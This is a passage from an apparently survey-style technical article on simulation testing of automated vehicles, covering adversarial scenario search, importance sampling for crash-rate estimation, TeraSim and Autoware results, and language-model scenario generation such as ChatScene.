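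Models also make errors in unfamiliar places. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026) surveys networks that learn to predict how a whole driving scene develops. It lists poor generalisation to new domains and drift over long simulations among the remaining problems.

Researchers could test extrapolation directly by removing one kind of event from the training data, such as all braking above 6 m/s², and comparing how often the model still produced it with how often it occurred in the original data. Yan and colleagues did not run such a test on NeuralNDE. Even a good result would apply only to events common enough to count, and testers would have to assume that it also held for rarer ones.

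## How do adversarial methods search for failures, and are the failures realistic?

A model fitted to recorded traffic may take a long time to produce a dangerous event, because it gives such events a low probability. Adversarial generation searches for them directly. A program controls one or more background vehicles, runs the scenario, measures how close the ego vehicle came to crashing, and changes the background vehicles' behaviour to make the next run more dangerous. This finds crashes quickly, but they may be crashes that no real driver would cause or that no driving software could prevent.

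### Danger minus implausibility

Let f be the software driving the ego vehicle and τ the trajectories of the background vehicles. R(τ, f) measures how dangerous the run was, for example by the smallest distance between the vehicles, and C(τ) measures how implausible the trajectories are. The program looks for the τ that maximises

R(τ, f) − λ · C(τ)

where the tester chooses the weight λ. Xu, Petiushko and colleagues (2025), in *DiffScene*, state the problem slightly differently, as maximising danger while keeping implausibility below a fixed limit.

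The weight λ largely determines what kind of crash the search finds. Suppose ramming the ego vehicle scores 1.0 for danger and 0.9 for implausibility, while a late cut-in scores 0.8 and 0.3. With λ = 0.1, ramming has the higher overall score, 0.91 to 0.77. With λ = 1, the cut-in does, 0.5 to 0.1. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020) warn in *Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios* that without a penalty the background vehicles may learn to drive straight at the ego vehicle, so they penalise the background vehicles for breaking traffic rules.

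### Four kinds of search

The most direct method is to alter existing trajectories. AdvSim, a system from 2021, does this while keeping the vehicles' motion physically plausible and the simulated sensor readings consistent with it, according to *ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In that paper's tests, AdvSim's scenarios led to a collision in 58.6% of runs, averaged over three ego vehicles. These vehicles were easy to make crash because their controllers, trained by reinforcement learning, received only four inputs: the vehicle's speed, its rate of turning, the distance to the next point on its route, and whether there was a vehicle in front.

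Evolutionary searches keep a population of scenarios and derive new ones from the most dangerous. *On-Demand Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents OSG, a system that uses a related method called particle swarm optimisation. Each particle is a concrete scenario whose parameter values lie within the ranges set by a logical scenario. After every round of simulation, the particle moves towards the best scenario it has found and the best one in its "species", a group of similar scenarios. Using several species helps stop the whole swarm from converging on one kind of crash, which is what happened with the genetic algorithm in the emergency-braking comparison.

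OSG measures danger by collisions and the shortest time to collision. It measures plausibility with a neural network that estimates how likely a scenario's parameters are, given recordings of real traffic. Raising a setting from 0 to 1 shifts the weight from plausibility to danger. For each driving system and setting, Yan and colleagues generated 1,000 scenarios of each of six types, such as cut-ins and left turns, and repeated the process ten times. The table shows the share of scenarios that ended in an accident.

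| Driving system under attack | Only plausibility counts | Equal weight | Only danger counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 9.0 (Baidu's driving software) | 4.0% | 25.5% | 37.9% |
| InterFuser (neural network) | 11.7% | 43.6% | 56.0% |
| TF++ (neural network) | 6.8% | 34.2% | 50.4% |
| Behavior Agent (written rules) | 6.1% | 22.3% | 34.6% |
| Highway Agent (written rules) | 6.5% | 20.9% | 29.8% |

Apollo received the true positions of other vehicles instead of sensor data, so its accidents reflect faults in planning and control, not in perception. Even the rates in the first column are far above any real accident rate, partly because the six types come from a US government list of situations that precede crashes.

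Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high reward. In adaptive stress testing, the program controls other road users step by step, and the ego vehicle is part of the environment to which it adapts. The reward for each action is typically the logarithm of its probability, with a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. These logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability, so the most likely sequence that ends in failure earns the highest total reward. For example, if a pedestrian steps into the road through three movements with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the sequence has a probability of 0.01. It would earn a higher reward than a sudden sprint with a probability of 0.0001, provided that both cause a crash. The probabilities come from an assumed model of behaviour, and if that model is wrong, the "most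 likely" failure may actually be unlikely.

According to Ding and colleagues, an early version of the method did not involve driving. A later one had a pedestrian cross in front of an autonomous vehicle, and versions after that also chose the starting conditions and ran in high-fidelity simulators.

A search for the single best attack can miss other weaknesses. Chen and colleagues therefore train several adversaries from random starting points, stop training each one when it finds an effective attack, and group the results by similarity. Their attacks significantly raised the collision rates of a rule-based lane-changing system and a learned one.

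DiffScene attacks through a diffusion model trained on harmless driving. At each step of noise removal, the program guides the attacking vehicle's trajectory towards a higher combined score:

score = w₁ · (−D + b · collision) + w₂ · r − w₃ · Σ|vₜ − v*|

Here D is the smallest distance between the two vehicles, "collision" is 1 if they crash and 0 otherwise, b is a bonus for crashing, and r is the share of its route that the ego vehicle fails to complete. The last term penalises the attacker for departing from an ordinary speed v*, and the three weights are set by hand. A second network estimates the score, and the program uses this estimate to choose the direction in which to adjust the trajectory. After each step, the program resets the start of the trajectory to the attacker's true initial state.

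Xu and colleagues tested DiffScene in the CARLA simulator against ego vehicles trained with three reinforcement learning algorithms, using 100 scenarios for each generator. DiffScene's scenarios were more dangerous than those of six other generators on three measures and closer to harmless driving on five. More attack steps made the scenarios more dangerous but less natural.

Closeness to harmless driving is an awkward measure of a crash's realism, because real drivers often drive abnormally before a crash. *AdvDiffuser* (2024), which also guides a diffusion model, measures realism by the share of background vehicles involved in collisions. Neither measure guarantees that a real car could follow the trajectory. Zhou and colleagues warn that diffusion models can produce scenarios that look plausible but are dynamically inconsistent, unless developers add physical constraints or filter the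 results.

### Crashes that nobody could avoid

A trajectory that a real car could follow may still make a poor test. In OSG's most dangerous cut-in, a car in the ego vehicle's blind spot abruptly changes lanes and hits it before it has time to react. Yan and colleagues consider this result useless to testers. In a more informative, medium-risk scenario, a slow car moved partly over the lane line and stopped, and InterFuser drove into it.

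Simple arithmetic can sometimes separate the two cases. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s when a car cuts in ahead at a constant 15 m/s, so the gap closes at 10 m/s. If the ego vehicle takes 0.5 seconds to react, the gap shrinks by 5 metres before it starts braking. If it then brakes at 8 m/s², the gap shrinks by a further 10² / (2 × 8) = 6.25 metres before the speeds match. Braking alone therefore avoids the crash only if

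gap > 10 × 0.5 + 10² / (2 × 8) = 11.25 m

With a gap of 12 metres, the ego vehicle avoids the other car by 75 centimetres, but with a gap of 10 metres it hits the car at a relative speed of about 4.5 m/s. Even if its software reacted instantly, the ego vehicle would need a gap of more than 6.25 metres to avoid a collision. Steering would not help much at 10 metres. If the ego vehicle swerved instead of braking, it would have half a second left after reacting, and even at a sideways acceleration of 8 m/s² it would move only 1 metre. That is enough to avoid a collision only if the other car is not yet fully in the lane.

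A search rewarded only for collisions will readily settle on gaps well below 11.25 metres, because these always cause a crash. The collision rate then measures how unfair the scenarios are as much as how well the software drives.

### ScenePilot and avoidable crashes

Ruan and colleagues designed ScenePilot to find crashes that were physically avoidable but that the ego vehicle failed to avoid. Ten times a second, it calculates a feasibility score and uses a neural network to estimate the ego vehicle's risk of collision. The feasibility score compares the gap between the vehicles with the shortest distance in which they could brake, and increases with how far they could move apart sideways before impact. It is meant to be negative when neither braking nor steering could prevent a crash.

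Reinforcement learning trains the attacking vehicle to raise the risk while keeping the feasibility score above a threshold. Whenever the score falls below the threshold, or will do so in the next step, the vehicle is trained only to restore feasibility. A higher threshold leaves the ego vehicle more room. In training for some of the scenarios, 37.6% of runs ended in a collision when the threshold was between 0 and 0.1, 10.7% when it was between 0.2 and 0.3, and none when it was 0.35.

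On the benchmark where AdvSim reached 58.6%, ScenePilot caused collisions in 89.3% of runs. ChatScene, which uses a language model, was next at 83.1%. For ScenePilot, Ruan and colleagues counted only the ten most dangerous runs from 3,000 training episodes on each route, so 89.3% is not the share of all its scenarios that end in a crash.

The crash rate also depends heavily on which system is driving. Ruan and colleagues used ScenePilot to generate 100 left-turn scenarios against CARLA's built-in autopilot, then replayed them with other systems. The autopilot crashed in 11% of the scenarios, and the more capable neural networks AIM-BEV and TransFuser crashed in 15% and 16%. The rule-based Behavior Agent crashed in 77%, and three simple controllers crashed in 57% to 88%. The average crash rate was 49% for ScenePilot and 38% for KING, an older generator.

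Retraining gives the best evidence that many of these crashes were avoidable. One of the simple controllers crashed in 85.4% of test scenarios on routes not used in retraining. After retraining on ScenePilot's scenarios, it crashed in 7.2%, compared with 13.4% after retraining on ChatScene's. The test scenarios came from several generators, so the improvement was not limited to ScenePilot's attacks. However, Ruan and colleagues saved several versions during retraining and reported the one with the fewest collisions among those that completed enough of the route, so both retrained crash rates are probably understated.

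ScenePilot also had fewer physically impossible moments before its crashes than ChatScene, but this comparison uses the same feasibility score that ScenePilot was trained to satisfy. The score also rests on two debatable assumptions. It allows no reaction time, which makes some crashes look more avoidable than they are, and it limits the ego vehicle's braking to 3 m/s², which makes some look less avoidable. With instant braking at 3 m/s², the ego vehicle in the cut-in example would need a gap of 16.7 metres instead of 11.25, so a crash that began with a 14-metre gap would count as unavoidable even though a real car could prevent it.

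### KG-ASG and the choice of crash

A collision can be avoidable and still be of little use to an engineer, for instance if three cars close in at once and it is unclear which one caused the crash. *KG-ASG* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) selects a type of crash before searching for trajectories that produce it. Its knowledge base draws on a US government classification of pre-crash situations, real crashes, traffic rules and driving statistics. Each entry links a type of collision to the circumstances in which it happens, the place where the vehicles meet and the behaviour that triggers it, such as hard braking or a failure to give way.

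A small language model, trained on 1,500 examples derived from this knowledge, reads a description of a recorded scene. It picks a type of collision, one vehicle to cause it and up to two others to restrict the ego vehicle's escape routes. Another network proposes 32 trajectories for each attacker, and the program chooses among them after checking road boundaries, traffic lights, physical limits and whether any supporting vehicle would hit the ego vehicle. If the ego vehicle escapes, the program tries up to five more times, adjusting the attack to how it escaped. For example, if the ego vehicle escaped by braking early, the program delays the danger to leave less room for braking.

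The experiments used nine-second scenes from Waymo's recordings. The table compares KG-ASG with three other methods. Wang and colleagues took the figures for those three from earlier papers, whose set-ups were similar but not identical. CAT chooses among candidate trajectories, while KING and AdvTrajOpt optimise trajectories directly. The realism figures, where lower is better, come from attacks on a replayed ego vehicle.

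| | CAT | KING | AdvTrajOpt | KG-ASG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success against a replayed ego vehicle | 91.4% | 40.9% | 70.5% | 92.6% |
| Success against a learned driver | 30.3% | 19.1% | 19.4% | 39.0% |
| Penalty for crossing lines | 9.08 | 6.06 | 10.16 | 0.00 |
| Penalty for implausible motion | 3.14 | 3.43 | 2.78 | 3.02 |
| Distance from real accelerations | 1.56 | 0.97 | 1.75 | 2.22 |
| Distance from real speeds | 7.23 | 255.5 | 6.18 | 0.89 |

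A replayed ego vehicle follows its recorded path whatever happens, so the results in the first row do not measure driving skill. A simple rule-based attacker in the same comparison hit the replayed vehicle every time. Every method did much worse against a learned driver that could react.

No method is the most realistic on every measure. KG-ASG's vehicles stay within the lines and travel at ordinary speeds, but their accelerations are the least like those of real drivers. KING produces the most natural accelerations but by far the least natural speeds. Wang and colleagues also report that 89.8% of KG-ASG's attacks broke the limits on acceleration when only the traffic rules were enforced. Adding the physical limits reduced this to 13.0% and barely affected the success rate, which was 92.4%. But 19.4% still broke the limits on sideways acceleration, although the paper describes these constraints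 as hard filters.

The collision knowledge did not make crashes more frequent. A version without the language model, but with the same number of attackers, succeeded in 93.0% of scenes. However, 43.6% of its scenarios involved several collisions, compared with none for the full system. Much of that improvement seems to come from the ban on extra collisions. With the language model fully trained, 68.8% of scenes ended in a valid crash caused by the chosen vehicle without the strict ban, compared with 92.2% with it.

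In 500 scenes with ego vehicles that react, retrying raised the success rate from 47.4% to 55.4% against the Intelligent Driver Model, and from 39.0% to 53.0% against a more capable controller.

### Limits inherited from the search space

An adversarial search can vary only what its designers allow, and the starting scene is often fixed. KG-ASG attacks only with vehicles already in the recording, so it cannot add a child or a runaway trailer. ScenePilot uses fixed routes, and Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that its scenarios vary mostly within a few critical seconds. *PCASim* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds its scenarios from recordings of urban intersections and adds dangerous behaviours from a list that includes tailgating and sudden braking.

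The permitted actions narrow the search further. *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity* by Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) only lets the attacker slow down, keep its speed or speed up. The attacker can block the ego vehicle or close a gap, but it can't learn to swerve. The background vehicles in Chen and colleagues' work also stay in their lanes.

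The measure of plausibility can bring back the limits that the search was meant to overcome. OSG's network learned from recordings what is natural, so if it rates an unrecorded event as almost impossible, the penalty steers the search away from that event. A penalty for breaking traffic rules similarly steers the search away from scenarios in which drivers run red lights, even though real drivers do so.

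The search also misses any danger that its designers did not define. A program that measures danger by the distance to other vehicles would not detect the danger if the ego vehicle drove into deep water at the flooded junction. The choice of measure can also reverse a comparison between driving systems. Yan and colleagues' overall safety score, which also includes time to collision, gives Apollo 85 out of 100 and Highway Agent 62. The score depends mostly on the equal-weight setting, but in the larger experiment at that setting Highway Agent had fewer accidents, 20.9% against 25.5%. The two systems also ran in different simulators.

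### Reaching combinations that nobody listed or recorded

These limits apply more to the elements of a scenario than to their combinations. A search can choose any values within its ranges, including combinations that don't appear in the recordings and that no engineer thought to list. Chen and colleagues argue that no database can cover everything that might happen on the road, and they intend their adversaries to generate what the recordings lack.

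Feedback from earlier tests makes the search practical. Suppose a crash happens only if three parameters each fall within a particular fiftieth of their range. A random test has a 1 in 125,000 chance of meeting all three conditions. If the danger increases a little each time one parameter is right, a program can adjust them one after another and find the crash in about 150 tests. But if nothing looks dangerous until all three are right, the program has no feedback and may do no better than chance.

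More dangerous scenarios also do not always reveal more kinds of failure. Yan and colleagues divided Apollo's crashes into 18 types by the position and relative speed of the vehicles. Each setting of OSG found at most 15 of them, but the five settings together found 17. One type of high-speed crash appeared only when plausibility had most of the weight. Yan and colleagues do not report how often each type occurred, so chance may explain some of the differences.

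Finding an unrecorded combination that causes a crash does not show how often that combination occurs in traffic. ScenePilot's 89.3% cannot be converted into crashes per mile, because its attackers learned to cause crashes and nobody recorded how much more likely this made each action than it is in real traffic. Methods that generate statistically weighted adversarial traffic do record this.

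## Can rare events be made frequent without distorting the measured crash rate?

Importance sampling lets testers simulate dangerous events far more often than they happen and still calculate how often those events would lead to a crash in ordinary traffic. The simulator makes each dangerous event more likely, records by how much, and gives any resulting crash proportionally less weight.

### Oversampling and weighting

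Let p(x) be the probability of event x in ordinary traffic, and f(x) the chance that the ego vehicle crashes when x happens. The crash rate is the average of f under p:

E_p[f] = Σ p(x) · f(x)

Suppose the simulator draws events from a different distribution, q. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

Σ p(x) · f(x) = Σ q(x) · f(x) · p(x)/q(x) = E_q[f · p/q]

A tester can therefore draw from q, multiply each result by the weight p(x)/q(x), and get the same average. Suppose one ordinary test in 10,000 includes a dangerous cut-in. The ego vehicle crashes in 20% of those tests and in no others, so its true crash rate is 0.00002 per test. The simulator includes a dangerous cut-in in half of its tests.

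| | Ordinary traffic (p) | Altered traffic (q) | Weight (p/q) | Chance of a crash (f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0002 | 20% |
| No cut-in | 0.9999 | 0.5 | 1.9998 | 0 |

A thousand altered tests contain about 500 cut-ins and 100 crashes. Weighting each crash by 0.0002 gives a total of 0.02, or an estimated 0.00002 crashes per test. The standard error is about 9.5% of the estimate. Achieving the same precision with ordinary traffic would take about 5.6 million tests.

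The method works only if q(x) is greater than zero wherever p(x) and f(x) both are. Suppose the car ahead also makes an emergency stop in one ordinary test in 20,000, and the ego vehicle crashes in 40% of these. These crashes double the true crash rate from 0.00002 to 0.00004. If q leaves out emergency stops, the estimate stays at 0.00002, and running more tests narrows the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

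Giving an event too small a probability is almost as bad. If q produces an emergency stop once in a million tests, each stop has a weight of 50. A thousand tests will almost certainly contain no stops, and if they did contain one that ended in a crash, the estimate would be more than 1,000 times the true rate.

### Altering one driver at a time

In 2021, Feng and colleagues applied importance sampling to their simulated Michigan highway traffic, in which every background vehicle chooses an action each second. Each test covers 400 metres, over which the vehicles near the ego vehicle take about 90 actions.

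Altering all of these actions would make the estimate useless, because the weight of a test is the product of the weights of its actions. Suppose each altered action has a weight of 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability. The product still averages 1, but the average of its square, which affects the margin of error, rises from 1.25 for one action to about 3 for five actions and about 500 million for 90. Almost every test would then have a weight near zero, so a handful of tests would determine the estimate.

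The researchers therefore alter the behavior of at most one background vehicle at a time, and only when it could endanger the ego vehicle. They call the result a naturalistic and adversarial driving environment. To justify altering only one vehicle, they cite US crash records from 2018, in which about 91.5% of fatal injuries came from crashes involving one or two vehicles.

Every second, the program rates each possible action of each nearby vehicle:

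criticality = exposure frequency × manoeuvre challenge

The exposure frequency is the probability of the action in ordinary traffic. The manoeuvre challenge is the probability that the action leads to a crash with the ego vehicle. The program adds up the criticality of each vehicle's actions. If the highest total exceeds a threshold, which can be zero, the program changes the action probabilities of the vehicle with that total. All other vehicles keep their ordinary probabilities.

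The chosen vehicle draws its action u from a mixture of two distributions:

q(u) = ε · P(u) + (1 − ε) · V(u)/C

P(u) is the exposure frequency, V(u) is the criticality of the action, C is the vehicle's total criticality, and ε is the fraction of the time the vehicle still behaves ordinarily. The table applies the formula to a car just ahead of the ego vehicle, using invented numbers and ε = 0.5.

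| Action of the car ahead | Exposure frequency | Challenge | Criticality | Altered probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed | 0.989 | 0 | 0 | 0.4945 | 2 |
| Brakes at 2 m/s² | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.105 | 0.095 |
| Brakes at 4 m/s² | 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.00004 | 0.4005 | 0.0025 |
| Brakes at 8 m/s² | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | none |

In ordinary traffic, the car's action in this second has a 0.00005 probability of leading to a crash. In the altered traffic, the probability is 0.016, about 320 times as high, and the weights bring the estimate back to 0.00005.

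After n tests, the program calculates

crash rate ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ crashᵢ · ∏ₖ P(uₖ)/q(uₖ)

where crashᵢ is 1 if test i ended in a crash and 0 otherwise, and the product covers the moments in that test at which the program altered a vehicle.

The program treats the ego vehicle as a black box, so it cannot compute the true manoeuvre challenge. It estimates the challenge using a stand-in for the vehicle, built from the Intelligent Driver Model and the lane-changing model MOBIL. A poor stand-in slows testing but does not bias the estimate, because the weights depend only on P and q, both of which are known exactly. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) reports that large differences between the stand-in and the real system greatly reduce efficiency.

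The ordinary share ε protects against such errors. Without it, the altered vehicle would never take an action that the stand-in wrongly rates as harmless, and the estimate would miss the crashes that action can cause. With ε = 0.5, the vehicle takes such an action half as often as in ordinary traffic, and a resulting crash counts double. The average is then correct, but only over a great many tests. If the stand-in does not share the ego vehicle's weakness, the method does not help a tester find it.

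### How many tests it saves

Feng and colleagues tested two ego vehicles, one driven by standard driver models and one by a neural network trained with reinforcement learning. They counted the tests needed to reduce the margin of error to 30% of the estimated crash rate.

| Ego vehicle | Ordinary traffic | Altered traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver models | 43.9 million tests | 87,400 tests | about 500 times |
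| Neural network | 141 million tests | 23,200 tests | about 6,000 times |

The program altered only 1.7% of nearby vehicles' actions when testing the vehicle with driver models and 1.5% when testing the one with a neural network. This averaged one or two actions per test, so the program multiplied only a few weights for each test. About 4.6% of the neural network vehicle's tests ended in a crash. In ordinary traffic, that vehicle would crash about once every 1.54 million miles, so each crash in the altered traffic counted on average as a few millionths of a crash.

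The researchers also compared the neural network's crashes in ordinary and altered traffic. After weighting, the rates of all five crash types agreed within the margin of error. This is good evidence that the method recovers the crash rate of the simulated traffic, because the researchers had actually run the 141 million ordinary tests.

The size of the saving is less certain. Over ten repeats of the tests at each of three values of ε, the vehicle with driver models needed 114,000 to 185,000 tests on average, a saving of 240 to 390 times. The neural network needed 2,270 to 9,400, a saving of 15,000 to 62,000 times. Part of this spread may come from stopping when the estimated margin of error reaches 30%, since a short run can look precise simply because no crash with a large weight has happened yet.

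A 30% margin is also too wide to detect the 20% improvement in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Reducing it to 3% would take about a hundred times as many tests, or 8.7 million for the vehicle with driver models. That is still only a fifth of the number needed in ordinary traffic for a 30% margin.

### Unbiased with respect to the traffic model

The method can never produce the event in the last row of the earlier table. If the car ahead braked at 8 m/s², it would very probably cause a crash, but Feng and colleagues' traffic model does not allow such hard braking. Its exposure frequency and criticality are therefore both zero, whatever the value of ε.

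Leaving out braking harder than 4 m/s² doesn't violate the condition on q, because p excludes it as well. The estimate is correct for traffic in which nobody brakes that hard. In their later work, the researchers define "unbiased" as having the same expected value as testing in the ordinary simulated traffic. More tests cannot show whether that simulated traffic resembles real traffic.

Wrong frequencies have a similar effect. If real drivers brake at 4 m/s² twice as often as simulated ones, the tests will find only half the crashes that such braking causes. This error is easier to correct afterwards, because a tester with a better estimate of p can recalculate the weights of the recorded tests without rerunning them, as long as q gave every relevant event a reasonable probability.

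### Dense reinforcement learning

The 2021 method uses a hand-designed formula to choose the altered probabilities. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, instead trained a neural network to choose them, aiming to make the margin of error as small as possible.

The network practises on tests drawn from a fixed distribution b, and receives a penalty for each crash equal to the product of two weights, p/q and p/b. Writing "crash" for 1 if a test ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, the average penalty is

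E_b[crash · (p/q) · (p/b)] = Σ crash · p²/q = E_q[crash · (p/q)²]

The variance of one weighted test under q is this quantity minus the square of the crash rate. Because the crash rate does not depend on q, a network that reduces its average penalty also reduces the variance.

To overcome the curse of rarity, the researchers remove moments when no crash is imminent from the training data and join the remaining ones. They keep moments such as another driver running a red light, an example given by Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility. In a simpler exercise, where the network only had to cause as many crashes as possible, this method removed 99.3% of all time steps. A network trained on the complete data made no progress, while one trained on the remaining 0.7% learned to raise the crash rate.

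On a simulated two-lane highway, reaching the 30% margin took an average of 91,000 tests with the trained network and 190 million in ordinary traffic, about 2,100 times as many. The 2021 method had already achieved reductions in this range. The new method's main advance was that it could also handle junctions and roundabouts. Testing a second ego vehicle in the same trained traffic, without retraining, was about 1,000 times faster than in ordinary traffic.

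In one of the experiments, a method that is unbiased in theory gave a wrong answer in practice. When the network trained on the traffic it was itself altering, instead of on the fixed distribution, it caused more and more crashes during training, but the final weighted estimate was too low. This was probably because it learned to avoid crashes with large weights, which carried the largest penalties but were also the most needed for an accurate estimate.

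The ordinary traffic comes entirely from recorded driving, but that does not justify the researchers' conclusion that their results "can represent the safety performance of AVs in the real world." Even in the crash-causing exercise, for example, the background vehicles could not brake harder than 4 m/s².

### TeraSim brings rules back in

The group's open-source city simulator, *TeraSim*, can include events missing from the recordings because engineers describe them by hand. Each of these events, called adversities, has a trigger, a behaviour and a probability. For a rear-end collision, the trigger might be that a driver comes within 20 metres of a vehicle travelling at least 5 m/s slower, and the behaviour that the driver fails to slow down. In other adversities, a pedestrian runs across the road against a red light, a cyclist swerves or a construction zone closes a lane.

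At the trigger threshold, the driver still has four seconds before impact and could avoid the crash by braking at just over 0.6 m/s². The situation is dangerous because the driver is inattentive, and a rule can describe that inattention even if no recording contains an example. Dense reinforcement learning then raises the probabilities of the adversities most likely to challenge the ego vehicle, and the weights correct for the increase.

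This removes the zero in the earlier table but, as with an ontology, only for events that an engineer has thought to include. Calculating the weights also requires the probability of each adversity in ordinary driving, which TeraSim sets from crash records.

The adversities can still combine in unplanned ways. In one test, a background vehicle cut in front of a car driven by Autoware, a widely used open-source driving system. Autoware braked to a stop, then set off very slowly, and an inattentive driver hit it from behind. Each adversity has its own rule, but the collision also depended on Autoware's hesitation, which no rule specified.

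### A driving test and a crash rate

In October 2026, the group published a two-part proposal for how an independent body could test autonomous vehicles. In the first part, Liu and colleagues correct the rate of dangerous events in their traffic model by adding rule-based human errors. Each simulated driver has a small probability of briefly overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles, which can lead to a dangerous cut-in or running a red light. A program adjusts the probabilities of different errors until the mix of simulated crashes resembles the real one.

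The simulated traffic has 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. The researchers take this as confirmation that the traffic is realistic, but crash statistics also guided the calibration, as they did for NeuralNDE.

A simulation that matches the real crash rate can also have inaccuracies that matter for testing. Suppose real drivers make 100 dangerous errors per million miles, and other people avoid a crash in 97% of cases, leaving 3 crashes. If simulated drivers avoid a crash in only 90% of cases, calibrating the simulation to the same crash rate will produce 30 errors per million miles. An ego vehicle that avoids a crash in half of these cases would then crash 15 times per million miles in the simulation but 50 times on the road.

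In the second part, Liu and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, the latest version of Autoware. They gave it the true positions of other road users instead of sensor data, so the results exclude perception failures.

The first of the two tests resembles a human driving test. It covers 14 skills with 783 cases, and the researchers ran each case three times. They left out trivially easy cases and cases in which no driver could avoid a crash. A single collision was enough to fail a skill.

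Autoware passed six skills and failed eight. It had also passed six of 14 in an earlier version of the study, which Liu and colleagues released in May 2025, but not the same six. The table shows every skill it failed at least once.

| Situation | May 2025: cases failed | October 2026: runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses away from a crossing | 79% | 79% |
| Oncoming car drifts into the lane | 100% | 71% |
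| Car turns left across Autoware's path | 37% | 56% |
| Car joins a roundabout in front of Autoware | 74% | 46% |
| Autoware turns right | 30% | 32% |
| Autoware joins a roundabout | 0% | 7% |
| Car turns right in front of Autoware | 54% | 3% |
| Autoware turns left across traffic | 0% | 3% |
| Car cuts in | 30% | 0% |
| Car in the next lane drifts over | 15% | 0% |

The test cases changed between the two versions. For example, cut-ins fell from 46 to 36, while left turns across traffic rose from 53 to 91. Passing therefore depends partly on which cases the tester chooses.

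Autoware's behavior in each test is more useful to a developer than its score. When an oncoming car drifted into its lane, Autoware did not steer away in any of the 153 runs. In nearly all the collisions with cars joining a roundabout, it braked at 0.5 m/s² or less, however dangerous the situation. It passed the cut-in test but always braked at about 2 m/s², even though the deceleration needed ranged from 0.1 to 4.9 m/s².

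The other test uses importance sampling to measure a crash rate. In about 3,500 simulated laps of Mcity's streets, which have traffic lights and roundabouts, Autoware had an estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. The same figure appears in the May 2025 version, so it does not come from a newer test. In an earlier experiment with TeraSim, Autoware's estimated rate was 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. Much of the drop in the ratio comes from the human benchmark, which rose from 1.86 to 3.00 crashes per million miles.

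Autoware crashes so often that estimating its crash rate hardly requires importance sampling. About 10,000 miles in unaltered traffic would produce some 30 crashes, enough for a rough estimate. A system as safe as a human driver would have to drive about 10 million miles to crash as many times. The experiment therefore shows that the whole procedure runs on a complete driving system in city traffic, but not that it can accurately measure the crash rate of a safe one. The best evidence for its accuracy on safe systems is still the comparison with hundreds of millions of ordinary tests on simulated highways.

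The laps also revealed faults that the researchers had not been looking for. At a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes planned a new path around a car that was edging in and then got stuck, but only when the two vehicles were in a particular position relative to each other. Autoware's developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it. Autoware also stopped at a green light because its prediction software, which did not account for traffic lights, predicted that a car on the crossing road would drive through a red one.

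The roundabout fault casts doubt on the driving test's claim of 95% confidence in a skill that a vehicle passes. The test assumes that a vehicle which handles one case will very probably handle similar ones, but it can miss a fault that appears only in one exact position, between two cases that the vehicle passes.

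## Can language models supply emergencies that rules and recordings lack?

A language model is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. The text includes crash reports, news stories and safety manuals, so the model can describe emergencies missing from a tester's rules and recordings. For example, it might suggest the police officer at the flooded junction before any engineer on the project had thought of it. But a simulator needs positions, speeds and a road, and converting a description into these often loses the unusual detail that made the emergency worth testing.

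### From a sentence to a simulation

Most systems start with a short request or a crash report. A language model turns this into a structured description of the road, the road users and their actions. The system then converts the description into simulator code and checks that the code runs, often returning error messages to the model for another attempt.

In *ChatScene*, an early example, Zhang, Xu and Li (2024) wanted scenarios in Scenic, a programming language for describing traffic scenes. Language models that wrote Scenic directly often produced code that did not run or called nonexistent functions, so the researchers built a library of working snippets. They split official examples into parts by hand, had GPT-4 write more in the same style, and corrected the results.

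ChatScene splits the language model's description of a scenario into the other road user's behaviour, the road and the starting position. For each part, it retrieves the code snippet whose description is closest in meaning, then joins the snippets into a script for the CARLA simulator. The script leaves some numbers open, such as how close the ego vehicle gets before the car ahead brakes. ChatScene tries 50 sets of numbers for each description and route. After every ten, it narrows the ranges towards values that caused collisions, and it keeps the two worst crashes.

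In the experiments, the language model wrote five descriptions for each of eight standard situations, such as an unprotected left turn. The resulting scenarios caused collisions in 83.1% of runs, compared with 67.6% for the best of four other generators. The ego vehicles used the same simple controllers that ScenePilot later attacked. When Zhang and colleagues retrained one of these controllers on some of the ChatScene scenarios, its collision rate on routes not used in retraining fell from 55.9% to 4.3%, compared with 13.5% after retraining on the best rival's scenarios.

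It is unclear how much of this success came from the language model. ChatScene kept only 100 of the 2,500 simulations it ran for each situation, so its collision rate also reflects an adversarial search. The eight situations came from a US government report, and the language model only filled in details, such as a cyclist who stops in the middle of a junction and dismounts.

The library also limits what ChatScene can simulate. ChatScene always retrieves the closest snippet, even if nothing in the library fits. If the library has no snippet for a police officer, a description of an officer waving cars through a flood might become an ordinary pedestrian standing in the road.

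### Reconstructing reported crashes

Other systems start from real crashes. *SG-CADVLM* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 109 crash reports from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. It gives each written report and a diagram of the road to a vision-language model, which can process both. The model first writes a file describing the road, then another describing how the vehicles move, with up to ten rounds of correction for each.

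The main difficulty was that the model tended to ignore details in the report and describe a typical road instead. To prevent this, the system calculates the score of each possible next word twice, once with the report and once without it, and combines the two:

adjusted score = (1 + α) · score with report − α · score without report

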